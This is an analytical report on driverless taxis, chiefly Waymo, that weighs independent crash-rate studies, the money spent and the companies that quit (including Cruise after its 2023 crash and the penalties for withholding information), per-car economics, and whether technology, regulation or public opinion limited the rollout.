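A year-by-year count of the crashes to which the software contributed would settle the matter. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made such a count for 2021 to 2024. They judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in 5 of 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police, and that it might have been in another 5. That's at most one such crash every 5 million miles. Nobody has published the same count for 2025 and 2026, when most of the miles were driven.

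### Checks from outside Waymo

Teoh and his co-authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), whose study found far fewer crashes. To account for the crashes that people fail to report, they removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing any that were on private property, happened with the automation off or weren't really crashes left 736. They then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the same crash in a car without costly sensors or a company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 159. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

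| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that people would report | 4.06 | 1.28 | 68% | 60–75% |
| With an injury | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% | 68–89% |

The injury result is close to Waymo's own, although the human and robotaxi rates are both much lower than in Waymo's analysis. Teoh and colleagues didn't scale up the human figure, and they usually left out a robotaxi crash if somebody complained of pain but then left the scene. Seven of the 64 crashes had injuries of unknown severity. Counting all seven as injury crashes would still leave Waymo 72% below the human rate.

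The researchers' judgment of which crashes people would report is the weak point. Federal data show that the police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged too minor to report, 42% of those they thought people might report, and 68% of those they thought people clearly would. If those shares hold for Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 80, or 1.6 per million miles. That is 60% below the human rate instead of 68%. The police may also be more likely to attend when a crashed car has nobody in it, so the true gap could be larger.

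Insurance claims provide another check because they don't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. These were 88% and 92% fewer than for human-driven vehicles in the same regions, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). Because the claims are for harm to other people, they better indicate what Waymo was responsible for than crash counts do. But two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate, and are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

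Swiss Re's baseline for human drivers also has a weakness. Chen and Shladover objected to its earlier study, of 3.8 million miles, because it used estimates of how far insured people drive in a year. The study also combined Phoenix and San Francisco, where driving conditions are very different.

Their own San Francisco study, which ranked Waymo's driverless cars ahead of Cruise's, counted all reported crashes, however minor.

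| In San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Self-driving cars with safety drivers | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

Cruise's rate is about four times as high as Waymo's or the Uber drivers'. Uber drivers may not have reported every minor crash, which would make Cruise look worse by comparison. But Waymo had to report under the same federal rules as Cruise, so differences in reporting are unlikely to explain the gap between the two companies.

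Cruise had published a much more flattering comparison, claiming that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. Its human benchmark was one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. Chen and Shladover argue that this benchmark may have counted some crashes twice, and that the researchers who calculated it had more confidence in a lower rate they didn't use. The 44 Cruise crashes in the table give a crash rate 7% lower than Cruise's benchmark, but almost four times that of the Uber drivers.

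### Objections to Waymo's figures

Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies that report the largest reductions. The company replies that journals have reviewed its methods, that it must report crashes by law, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The agreement with the IIHS's results is stronger evidence than any of these, but the two sets of results aren't fully independent. Teoh and Kidd helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for studies of this kind, and their analysis uses Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions.

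Overstated mileage is a minor concern, because if Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the injury reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%. The companies' crash descriptions are a bigger concern. Jang's first study found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle, but a language model that read the companies' descriptions recognised only seven of them. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, 18% of the descriptions mentioned nothing that would make the crash worth reporting. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using the separate data fields for injuries, airbags and damage, as Waymo's own comparison mostly does.

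The choice of benchmark can change the result more than any error in the cars' data. The clearest case is San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most.

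Waymo's choice makes more sense for a taxi service, but its overall result depends heavily on that choice. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles and 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers.

| Change to Waymo's comparison | Injury reduction |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Halve the San Francisco benchmark | 76% |
| Don't correct for unreported crashes | 74% |
| Leave out San Francisco | 73% |

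None of these changes comes close to removing the advantage. The IIHS found a much smaller advantage, 35%, in San Francisco when it counted all reportable crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that this may reflect local reporting habits. Injury crashes make up 53% of police-reported crashes in San Francisco and 29% in Phoenix, so San Francisco's records probably omit many minor crashes by human drivers.

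Streetsblog also objected, in a headline, that the average driver is too easy to beat. Teoh and colleagues say that crashing less than people do doesn't by itself make a car "safe". Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. That's a fair answer. Even if careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. Comparing Waymo with only the latest car models also makes little difference, since Swiss Re still found reductions of 86% and 90%.

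Empty cars complicate the comparison more, because they have fewer people to hurt. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that the IIHS studied. Jang found that 14% of the more serious crashes involving an empty driverless car injured somebody, compared with 44% when the car had someone in it and 66% for human-driven vehicles. He estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in severity. If having people aboard every car raised Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion, its 82% reduction would fall to roughly 72%.

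Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down 82%. This is good evidence that the cars avoid violent crashes and don't just have fewer people in them. Having no passenger to injure is also a real benefit, as long as the empty car isn't adding traffic. But if half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, it drives two miles for each mile with a rider. Waymo's injury crashes per mile with a rider would then be 64% below the rate for human drivers.

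Finally, a crash rate omits failures that don't end in a crash. A Waymo that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone slightly lowers the company's crash rate, because it adds miles without adding a crash. Waymo says its safety case, not this comparison, is meant to determine whether the cars are safe enough. It also notes that the comparison does count crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo that has stopped in the road.

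## The money spent and the companies that closed

Waymo's cars drove hundreds of millions of miles to build their safety record, and fares covered only a small part of the cost. Companies developing robotaxis had to pay for engineers, vehicles and tests for years before they had a service to sell. Most gave up or sold the work before then.

### What the industry spent

Published totals differ in what they include. In late 2017, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, added up more than 160 announced deals since 2014 and got about $80 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Will $80 Billion Investment in Self-Driving Cars Be a Waste?* (2018). The deals covered chips, sensors, maps and ride apps as well as driving software. They also included takeovers, in which the money goes to a company's previous owners and doesn't pay for research. The total omits any spending that companies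 didn't announce.

By 2022, the usual estimate of spending on self-driving car research and development was $100 billion. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #22* traces the figure to the consultancy McKinsey, via a Bloomberg article. That October, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, gave investors a similar number and added that "no one has a profitable business model at scale", according to CUNY (2022), a journalism school's news site.

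Vidal and Gupta (2026) report another $10.2 billion of private equity deals in 2025 and $23.3 billion in the first four months of 2026. Adding these to McKinsey's figure gives more than $130 billion, even without 2023, 2024 or most of 2026. Companies have not yet spent all of that money.

Figures for single companies are easier to interpret, though they don't all measure the same thing either.

| Owner and project | Amount | What it measures |
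|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Cruise | Over $10 billion | Operating losses from 2016 to 2024, including other investors' money |
| Ford, self-driving work including Argo AI | Over $4 billion | Planned spending |
| Volkswagen, Argo AI | $3.1 billion | $1 billion in funding, a subsidiary valued at $1.6 billion, and $500 million paid to Ford for shares |
| Uber, self-driving unit | About $2.5 billion | A press estimate of spending up to 2020 |
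| Apple, car project | Over $10 billion | A press estimate of spending over a decade |
| Alphabet, "Other Bets" | Over $30 billion | Losses from 2016 to about 2025 on Waymo and unrelated ventures |
| Waymo | About $27 billion | Money raised, including Alphabet's share |

The Cruise figure comes from Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Ford's comes from EV Design & Manufacturing's *Volkswagen finalizes Argo AI investment, keeping collaboration with Ford on track*, and Volkswagen provided the breakdown of the Argo deal. The technology site The Information made the Uber estimate, and The New York Times made the Apple estimate. Alphabet's losses come from ARPU, a newsletter, and Waymo's fundraising comes from *Waymo*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The last two rows overlap, so adding up the column would count some money twice.

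The size of Cruise's 2024 loss depends on the accounting. It was $3.0 billion according to the operating figures in GM (2025), but Quartz's *General Motors Company (GM) reports earnings* gives an adjusted loss of $1.7 billion, which excludes costs that GM treats as exceptional, such as those of shutting the robotaxi business.

### Why the funding can end suddenly

An investor in a self-driving company has to keep paying without knowing how many nines remain. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion a year, needs two years for each nine, and will be worth $20 billion once its cars are reliable enough. Its investors want a 10% annual return, so a dollar that arrives in *t* years is worth 1/1.1*ᵗ* dollars to them today.

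| Nines still needed | Years | Further spending | Value of the project today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $6 billion | +$8.9 billion |
| 3 | 6 | $9 billion | +$4.8 billion |
| 4 | 8 | $12 billion | +$1.3 billion |
| 5 | 10 | $15 billion | −$1.5 billion |

Each extra nine of reliability adds to the cost and delays the return. A demonstration ride would probably feel the same whether two nines remain, which would make the project a good investment, or five, which would make it a bad one.

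Money already spent doesn't affect this calculation. An investor who expected to need two nines, and learns four years later that three more remain, should still carry on, because the project is worth $4.8 billion from that point. Investors can therefore sensibly keep paying for years while every forecast fails. A serious crash can end the funding quickly, because investors may conclude that five nines remain instead of two. The company may also lose its permits, which delays revenue further.

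### Argo AI

Ford began funding Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up, in 2017 with a pledge of $1 billion. At the time, Ford expected to bring level 4 technology broadly to market by 2021, Just Auto reports. Volkswagen joined in 2020, and by 2022 each carmaker owned about 39% of the company, which had 2,000 employees.

Argo AI closed in October 2022. Ford's finance chief said that putting robotaxis on the streets would take billions more, with no clear date for turning a profit, according to CBS News' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*. Argo had looked for new investors and found none. Ford chose to spend on driver assistance, which it could sell sooner, and its decision led Volkswagen to leave too, Fortune (2022) reported.

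In 2022, Ford took a charge of $2.7 billion on Argo, and Volkswagen took one of €1.9 billion. Neither figure measures what Argo spent. Ford had recorded a gain of $3.5 billion when Volkswagen bought into Argo, although Volkswagen was paying Ford only $500 million for shares. Much of Ford's 2022 charge therefore reversed an earlier paper gain.

Argo's closure didn't follow a notorious crash. Its owners simply stopped believing that the payoff was close enough to justify the cost.

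### Cruise

On the day Argo closed, Cruise still looked like a success. GM was forecasting $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025. GM had paid $581 million for a majority stake in 2016, according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024), and later investors had valued the company at $30 billion.

Cruise stopped its robotaxi service after the October 2023 crash and the loss of its California permits. Mathews (2024) recalls that GM's executives said for more than a year that the service would return, so the decision in December 2024 to stop funding it came as a surprise. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, said that robotaxis were not GM's core business.

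Cruise was running out of cash, which seems to be why GM had to decide that winter. Cruise's operations used $2.2 billion in cash during 2024, or about $6 million a day, and it ended the year with $308 million, enough for about seven weeks at that pace. Almost all of the $257 million in revenue it reported for the year came from inside GM.

GM expected to cut its spending by more than $1 billion a year by ending Cruise's robotaxi development, while keeping Cruise's engineers to work on driver assistance.

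### Other exits

Many smaller programmes ended in a sale. Uber suspended its road tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. At the end of 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in that company. Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021. Apple bought the start-up Drive.ai but cancelled its own car in 2024. Cruise bought another start-up, Voyage, and later gave up too. Ghost Autonomy closed in 2024. Even Waymo stopped developing self-driving trucks in 2023.

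### Who is still paying

In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, including the new money, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth*. Investors had valued it at just over $45 billion in October 2024. Alphabet, which already owned most of Waymo, supplied $13 billion of the round, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Claims Journal. Outsiders put in about $3 billion, and some of them were already shareholders, so the valuation rests on a fairly small purchase by investors with no earlier stake to protect. Waymo borrowed another $5 billion in the autumn, partly to buy cars, Dimauro reports.

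Waymo's round made up more than two thirds of the sector's private funding in early 2026. Among newer companies, the British start-up Wayve has raised $2.8 billion at a valuation of $8.6 billion, according to Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*. Sacra thinks these companies could build their systems with a third to a fifth of the capital the first wave needed, because they need less mapping and engineering for each city. That is plausible, since they can start from much better AI models, but their totals may still grow, as Cruise's did after looking small in its early years.

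Tesla and Zoox don't depend on funding rounds. Tesla can use the income from its cars and driver-assistance subscriptions, and Amazon pays for Zoox, which opened in Las Vegas with free rides. Baidu's robotaxi unit also has a large parent business, and its vehicles are much cheaper. Baidu said in 2024 that its RT6 robotaxi cost less than $30,000, though Chinese taxi fares are also far below American ones.

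### What one robotaxi earns

Waymo doesn't publish its accounts, so any estimate for one car must combine public figures with assumptions. Its 4,000 cars give between 500,000 and 600,000 rides a week, or about 20 a day each. Sacra estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue was $355 million in February, when it gave about 400,000 rides a week, or about $17 a ride. In California, each ride takes about 8.2 miles of driving, including miles without a passenger, according to the data in Hubbard. At that rate, a car covers about 60,000 miles a year.

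| Item | Basis | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | 20 rides a day at $17 | 124,000 |
| Vehicle | Sacra's $80,000, spread over four years, plus a 10% return on the average $40,000 tied up | −24,000 |
| Electricity, tyres and repairs | Assumed 20 cents a mile | −12,000 |
| Cleaning, charging staff and depot | Assumed $50 a day | −18,000 |
| Insurance | Assumed | −10,000 |
| Remote assistance | One agent for every 43 cars, at an assumed $30 an hour | −6,000 |
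| Card fees, rider support and roadside crews | Assumed | −10,000 |
| **Left over** | | **44,000** |

Remote help is one of the smallest costs. Hubbard's figures show about four stops for remote assistance per 100 rides, or less than one a day for this car.

The surplus is sensitive to several of the other figures.

| Change | Left over per car each year |
|---|---|
| None | $44,000 |
| The car costs $160,000 | $20,000 |
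| Demand falls to 12 rides a day | $6,000 |
| The average fare falls to $10 | −$7,000 |
| A safety driver sits in the car 16 hours a day at $30 an hour | −$131,000 |

The last row shows why reliability matters so much to the finances. Until the company can remove the safety driver, it loses money on every car it adds, so expansion can't make it profitable. After that, the main risk is too little demand. Waymo's share of empty miles in California rose from 41% to 48% in a single quarter. If its fleet grows towards the planned 20,000 cars much faster than ridership, most of the surplus will disappear.

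### Whether Karpathy was right about the economics

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that Waymo had few cars because "they're not economical". He was counting both the cars' running costs and the capital spent on the whole system.

If the estimate above is roughly right, he was probably too pessimistic about running costs, at least by 2026, and an average Waymo may well pay for itself. But he was right about the business as a whole. At $44,000 each, 4,000 cars would contribute $176 million a year, and the 20,000 Waymo plans would contribute $880 million. Alphabet's Other Bets have lost about $3 billion a year on average. Waymo would need nearly 70,000 cars to cover a loss of that size.

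His explanation for the small fleet is only partly right. In 2018 Waymo arranged to buy up to 82,000 cars from Jaguar and Chrysler, so it could have had far more vehicles. But for most of the years since, it could run them without safety drivers in only one or two cities. The fleet was uneconomical largely because the software wasn't reliable enough.

### What an investor in 2016 needed to know

Investors in 2016 had some fairly accurate estimates of how a robotaxi would operate. McKinsey forecast a cost of $0.67 a mile, in a report that Naked Capitalism's *Will the Cost of a “Self-Driving Taxi” Really Be Sixty-Seven Cents* (2016) criticised in detail. McKinsey assumed in a footnote that a taxi would drive 70,000 miles a year with 50% utilisation. Waymo's cars now drive about 60,000 miles a year, a little over half of them with a rider, which is close to both assumptions.

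The cost forecast was much too low. The estimate above comes to $1.34 for each mile driven, or $2.58 for each mile with a passenger, excluding software engineers' pay. Robotaxis might have replaced many private cars at $0.67 a mile, but at today's fares they compete mainly with taxis and Uber, a smaller market.

The investor also needed to know that the work would take about ten years and which owner would pay for it throughout. Ford had the money to continue with Argo but chose not to, while Alphabet kept funding Waymo. In 2016, an investor could not have worked out from a correct forecast of the technology which company would keep paying.

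Investing early was also expensive. At a required return of 10% a year, a dollar invested in 2016 had to grow to $2.59 by 2026. Investors who bought into Waymo in October 2024, after it had removed the driver in several cities, more than doubled their money on paper in 16 months.

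## Whether technology, law or public opinion slowed the rollout

Waymo took about ten years to turn a good prototype into a large taxi service. This delay is much stronger evidence for Karpathy's march of nines if engineers spent most of it removing rare failures than if the cars were ready early and had to wait for permits or public trust.

### What each explanation predicts

| If the main limit was | Places with permissive laws should have had | A company with a new permit should have |
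|---|---|---|
| Technology | No large service until the software was good enough | Expanded slowly |
| Law | Large services years before other places | Expanded at once |
| Public opinion | Legal services with few riders | Struggled to fill its cars |

The causes also affect each other. A crash can frighten voters, who may then push officials to hold back permits. But the three explanations predict different rollout dates in different places, so we can test them.

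### Places that allowed driverless cars early

Arizona is the best test of whether law slowed the rollout. Its governor invited companies to test self-driving cars in 2015 and explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside in March 2018. When one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe later that month, he stopped Uber's tests but let Waymo carry on. Waymo also had Alphabet's money and an arrangement to buy up to 82,000 cars. Yet it didn't open a driverless service to the public until October 2020, and in March 2022 it was still giving only hundreds of rides a week in Phoenix. Arizona's law caused almost none of this delay, though the pandemic caused some of it and demand in the suburbs may have been low.

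Other states had a similar experience.

| State | Law allowed driverless cars from | First driverless rides for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2017 | Late 2022 (a small Cruise service), then Waymo in March 2025 |
| Arizona | 2018 | October 2020 |
| California | 2018, with permits | 2022 (Cruise, at night in part of San Francisco) |
| Florida | 2019 | January 2026 |

Texas barred its cities from making their own rules for self-driving cars. California had the strictest permit requirements of the four states, but it got driverless rides before Texas and more than three years before Florida.

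China provides a different test, because some of its city governments actively sponsored robotaxis by setting up test zones and fitting roads with sensors. In August 2022 Baidu won the country's first permits to charge for rides with no staff in the car, in Wuhan and Chongqing, and started with five cars in each city. It did not have more than 400 in Wuhan until 2024. Waymo's service also began to grow quickly in 2023 and 2024, under very different laws. The simplest explanation is that the software became good enough in both countries at about the same time.

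Waymo could have built a much larger service in Phoenix without any change in the law, and it already had far more cars on order than it could use. More money might still have helped, and one could argue that investors would have spent more if New York had been open too, not just a few permissive states.

### California's two permits

A robotaxi company in California needs approval from two agencies. The DMV decides whether its cars may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers for driverless rides. To get the commission's approval, the company must submit a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car and get help. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for Waymo.

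| Request | DMV approved the area | Waymo filed with the commission | Commission approved | Days from filing to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless fares, San Francisco | – | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| San José and nearby areas | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
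| San Diego, Sacramento and the Ojai van | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The last request is the clearest case of procedure slowing the rollout. The two agencies' approvals came 266 days apart. Waymo took 68 of those days to file, compared with eight or nine for the earlier expansions. Commission staff then took 93 days to ask for more information, Waymo answered in 14, and staff took another 91 to approve the plan.

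The staff wanted to know how Waymo kept children from riding alone and how it protected riders when its service broke down. The second question was reasonable, since the San Francisco power cut the previous December had affected hundreds of Waymo's cars, but the staff could have asked it in February.

California's permits probably delayed service in San Diego by less than nine months. The DMV's approval let Waymo run cars there without a driver from November 2025, but Waymo didn't remove the driver until July 2026. It may not have been ready, or it may have seen no reason to hurry before it could charge for rides. Tampa is a rough comparison, because Waymo launched in both cities on the same day and Florida has no similar fare permit. Waymo had announced its move into Tampa only ten months before the launch, but had begun supervised tests in San Diego about 20 months before it. This suggests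 that California's permits did delay the San Diego launch somewhat.

In other cases, Waymo had permission long before it made full use of it. It opened to everyone in San Francisco ten months after the commission approved fares for driverless rides there, and in Los Angeles eight months after approval. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) shows that by March 2025 the DMV had approved an operating domain that included freeways, but Waymo began offering riders freeway trips that November. The same approval covered San Diego and Sacramento, but Waymo had not opened in Sacramento by mid-November 2026.

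The growth in self-driving car trips in California also suggests that the state's rules weren't the main limit on the rollout. Trips rose 112-fold under the same basic rules, from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, according to SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Permitting Framework* (2025).

San Francisco officials wanted stricter permits. SFCTA (2025) proposed requiring companies to earn each expansion by meeting performance standards, and complained that the state had not adopted the idea. California's April 2026 rules took a small step in that direction by requiring 50,000 supervised test miles before a company can remove the driver from an ordinary car. In 2025, Waymo's supervised cars in California drove that far about every five days.

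### The Cruise crash

San Francisco had warned the state about driverless cars before the crash that ended Cruise's service. In January 2023 SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, urged the state's utilities commission not to let Waymo charge for rides throughout the city, citing emergency calls about cars that had stopped in traffic for minutes to hours. On 10 August the commission let both Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides across the city at all hours. Hundreds of people had testified for and against this at a six-and-a-half-hour hearing, according to AllSides' *San Francisco’s robotaxi experiment is getting out of hand* (2023). Within days Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews, and the company agreed to halve its fleet.

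On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody aboard. The car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car began pulling over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it clears the road, but Cruise's engineers had not allowed for a person trapped under the car. This was a typical long-tail failure. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay put in similar crashes. The company might have kept its permits if it had fully reported what happened.

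Cruise's staff met several agencies the next day. The DMV says Cruise showed it the video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff tried to play the full video in several meetings but had connection problems, and that they didn't mention the dragging aloud, choosing to let officials discover it for themselves. More than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging, the most serious part of the crash, out of its account to journalists and its first written reports to NHTSA.

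The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. Cruise received financial penalties in 2024.

| Agency | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
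| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report, which Cruise admitted |

The $2.1 million total was about what Cruise's operations used in eight hours in 2024. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more because it could no longer run the business it was building.

The law ended Cruise's service in California, but Cruise's product was unfinished. Its cars had crashed about four times as often per mile as Waymo's in the same city. California also treated the two companies differently after the crash. Commission staff approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles five months later, only 42 days after Waymo applied.

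Part of the problem was that the DMV's old rules only let it suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly, so it had to ask Cruise to shrink its fleet voluntarily. The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, hours, area or types of road. That November, it ordered Waymo to stay off freeways but let the rest of the company's service continue.

### Where law still blocks robotaxis

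New York is the strongest evidence that law has limited the rollout since 2025. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to allow robotaxi services outside New York City. The mayor, the taxi industry and unions have kept Waymo out of the city, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). The city is a large market, with taxis and ride-hailing cars giving at least as many rides in a day as Waymo gives nationwide in a week.

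Companies have lobbied to change this. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million on lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). However, $12.7 million of that came from an Uber-backed group campaigning about car insurance, so the sum spent on robotaxis was much smaller. In September, a new Waymo-backed group began promoting self-driving cars as a way to make roads safer (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

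Washington, D.C., lets companies test with a person behind the wheel but had no permit for a driverless taxi service when Waymo announced its plans there. Waymo missed its 2026 target in the city at least partly for that reason. In Massachusetts, where Waymo also lacks permission for a driverless service, drivers' unions rallied and testified against the company in October, according to *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026).

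The Minneapolis city council passed an ordinance that would have required a licensed driver in every self-driving car, with immediate access to the controls and pay of at least the minimum wage. Waymo called it a "de facto ban", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*. That is fair, since paying someone even $16 an hour to sit in a robotaxi for 16 hours a day would turn the car's estimated surplus into a loss of about $49,000 a year. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance. On 15 October 2026 the council failed to override him, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026).

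Waymo's choice of cities shows that law affects where a company operates once its software works. Six of the ten cities Waymo opened in 2026 are in Texas and Florida, as are all of Tesla's driverless cars. Both states had already had permissive laws for years, but the laws made little difference until companies had cars that could drive there by themselves.

### What the surveys show

AAA, an American motoring organisation, has for years asked drivers whether they are afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The 2017 figure comes from Fortune (2017), the 2021 to 2024 figures from Teslarati (2024), and the latest from FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

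| Year of survey | Share afraid |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 78% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear of self-driving cars was highest when states such as Texas were passing permissive laws. It rose 13 points between the 2022 survey and the 2023 survey, which took place months before the Cruise crash. The first survey after the crash found slightly less fear. So national opinion doesn't seem to follow individual crashes closely, and it didn't determine where companies could operate.

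People haven't become much more comfortable with driverless cars as robotaxi service has grown. In February 2026, 71% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). A Gallup poll reported by the Miami Herald found that 13% of Americans considered driverless cars the safest option, down from 18% in 2018. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) also found that drivers had become less comfortable with robotaxis.

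A taxi company doesn't need most people to be comfortable with driverless cars. In the Pew survey, 23% of adults, or about 60 million people, were at least somewhat comfortable with riding in one. If one in a hundred of them rode once a week, that would be enough to fill all of Waymo's rides. Most of the 60 million live outside Waymo's service areas, but its growth in the cities it serves suggests that, for most of its history, fear hasn't left it short of riders.

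In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had used a driverless car were very or extremely comfortable with riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of this gap must exist because nervous people don't book rides.

San Francisco gives better evidence that experience changes opinion, because surveys there include people who share the streets with the cars but don't ride in them. Support for driverless passenger service rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). GrowSF is an advocacy group, but a San Francisco Chronicle poll described by Mass Transit also found largely positive views. Cruise's departure may have helped by removing the cars that crashed more often. The city government's attitude changed too, and the mayor has welcomed Waymo's cars to Market Street, one of the main downtown streets, according to the City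 of San Francisco.

### Cones, fires and city councils

Opponents have also tried to stop the cars directly. In Chandler, Arizona, people threw rocks at Waymo's test vans and slashed their tyres in 2017 and 2018. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a robotaxi. A crowd there burned a Waymo in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several in June 2025, after which Waymo temporarily stopped serving part of the city. Waymo lost cars and some days of service to these attacks, but its ridership rose about fivefold between May 2024 and April 2025.

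Unions and taxi drivers are a more lasting obstacle because they can influence legislation. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 adults, which found low confidence in both the cars' driving and their effect on driving jobs. Another nine of reliability would address the concern about driving but worsen the one about jobs, because a car that works better replaces more drivers.

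In California, cities have little power to act on either concern. San Diego's public transport agency protested against Waymo's latest expansion, warning that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks and that the service would hurt taxi drivers, and asked for local governments to have a say. The California Public Utilities Commission rejected the protest because it had already decided these questions or they were outside its staff's authority. On 14 September 2026, two weeks after Waymo opened in San Diego, the city council unanimously asked the state to let cities decide, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that transport officials repeated the request in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

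### Liability and insurance

If a driverless taxi causes a crash, an injured person has no driver to sue and will usually claim against the company that runs or built the car. California also sends traffic violation notices to the manufacturer and requires companies to carry insurance before they can charge for driverless rides. Tesla faces much less of this risk with supervised FSD, because responsibility stays with the owner.

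Ordinary claims don't seem large enough to have stopped a robotaxi business. Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Even at $1 million each, they would cost about eight cents a mile, or less than $5,000 a year for a busy car. A software fault that affects thousands of cars at once would be much harder to insure against, because one mistake could lead to many claims. That risk gives a robotaxi company a good reason to expand slowly, even where the law would let it expand faster.

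### How the causes changed over time

Before 2020, technology was almost the only limit on the rollout. Arizona and Texas had opened their roads to driverless cars, and California allowed driverless tests, but no company had software that could run a large service, so more permissive laws elsewhere would have changed very little.

From 2020 to 2024, technology was still the main limit, although permits added months in California. In San Francisco, Waymo took 27 months to go from its first driverless cars to opening to everyone, and 17 of those months passed before state regulators approved driverless fares. Even if permits caused that entire 17-month wait, Waymo took another ten months to open fully. The state's caution was partly justified, since Cruise's cars caused serious trouble within days of getting broader permission.

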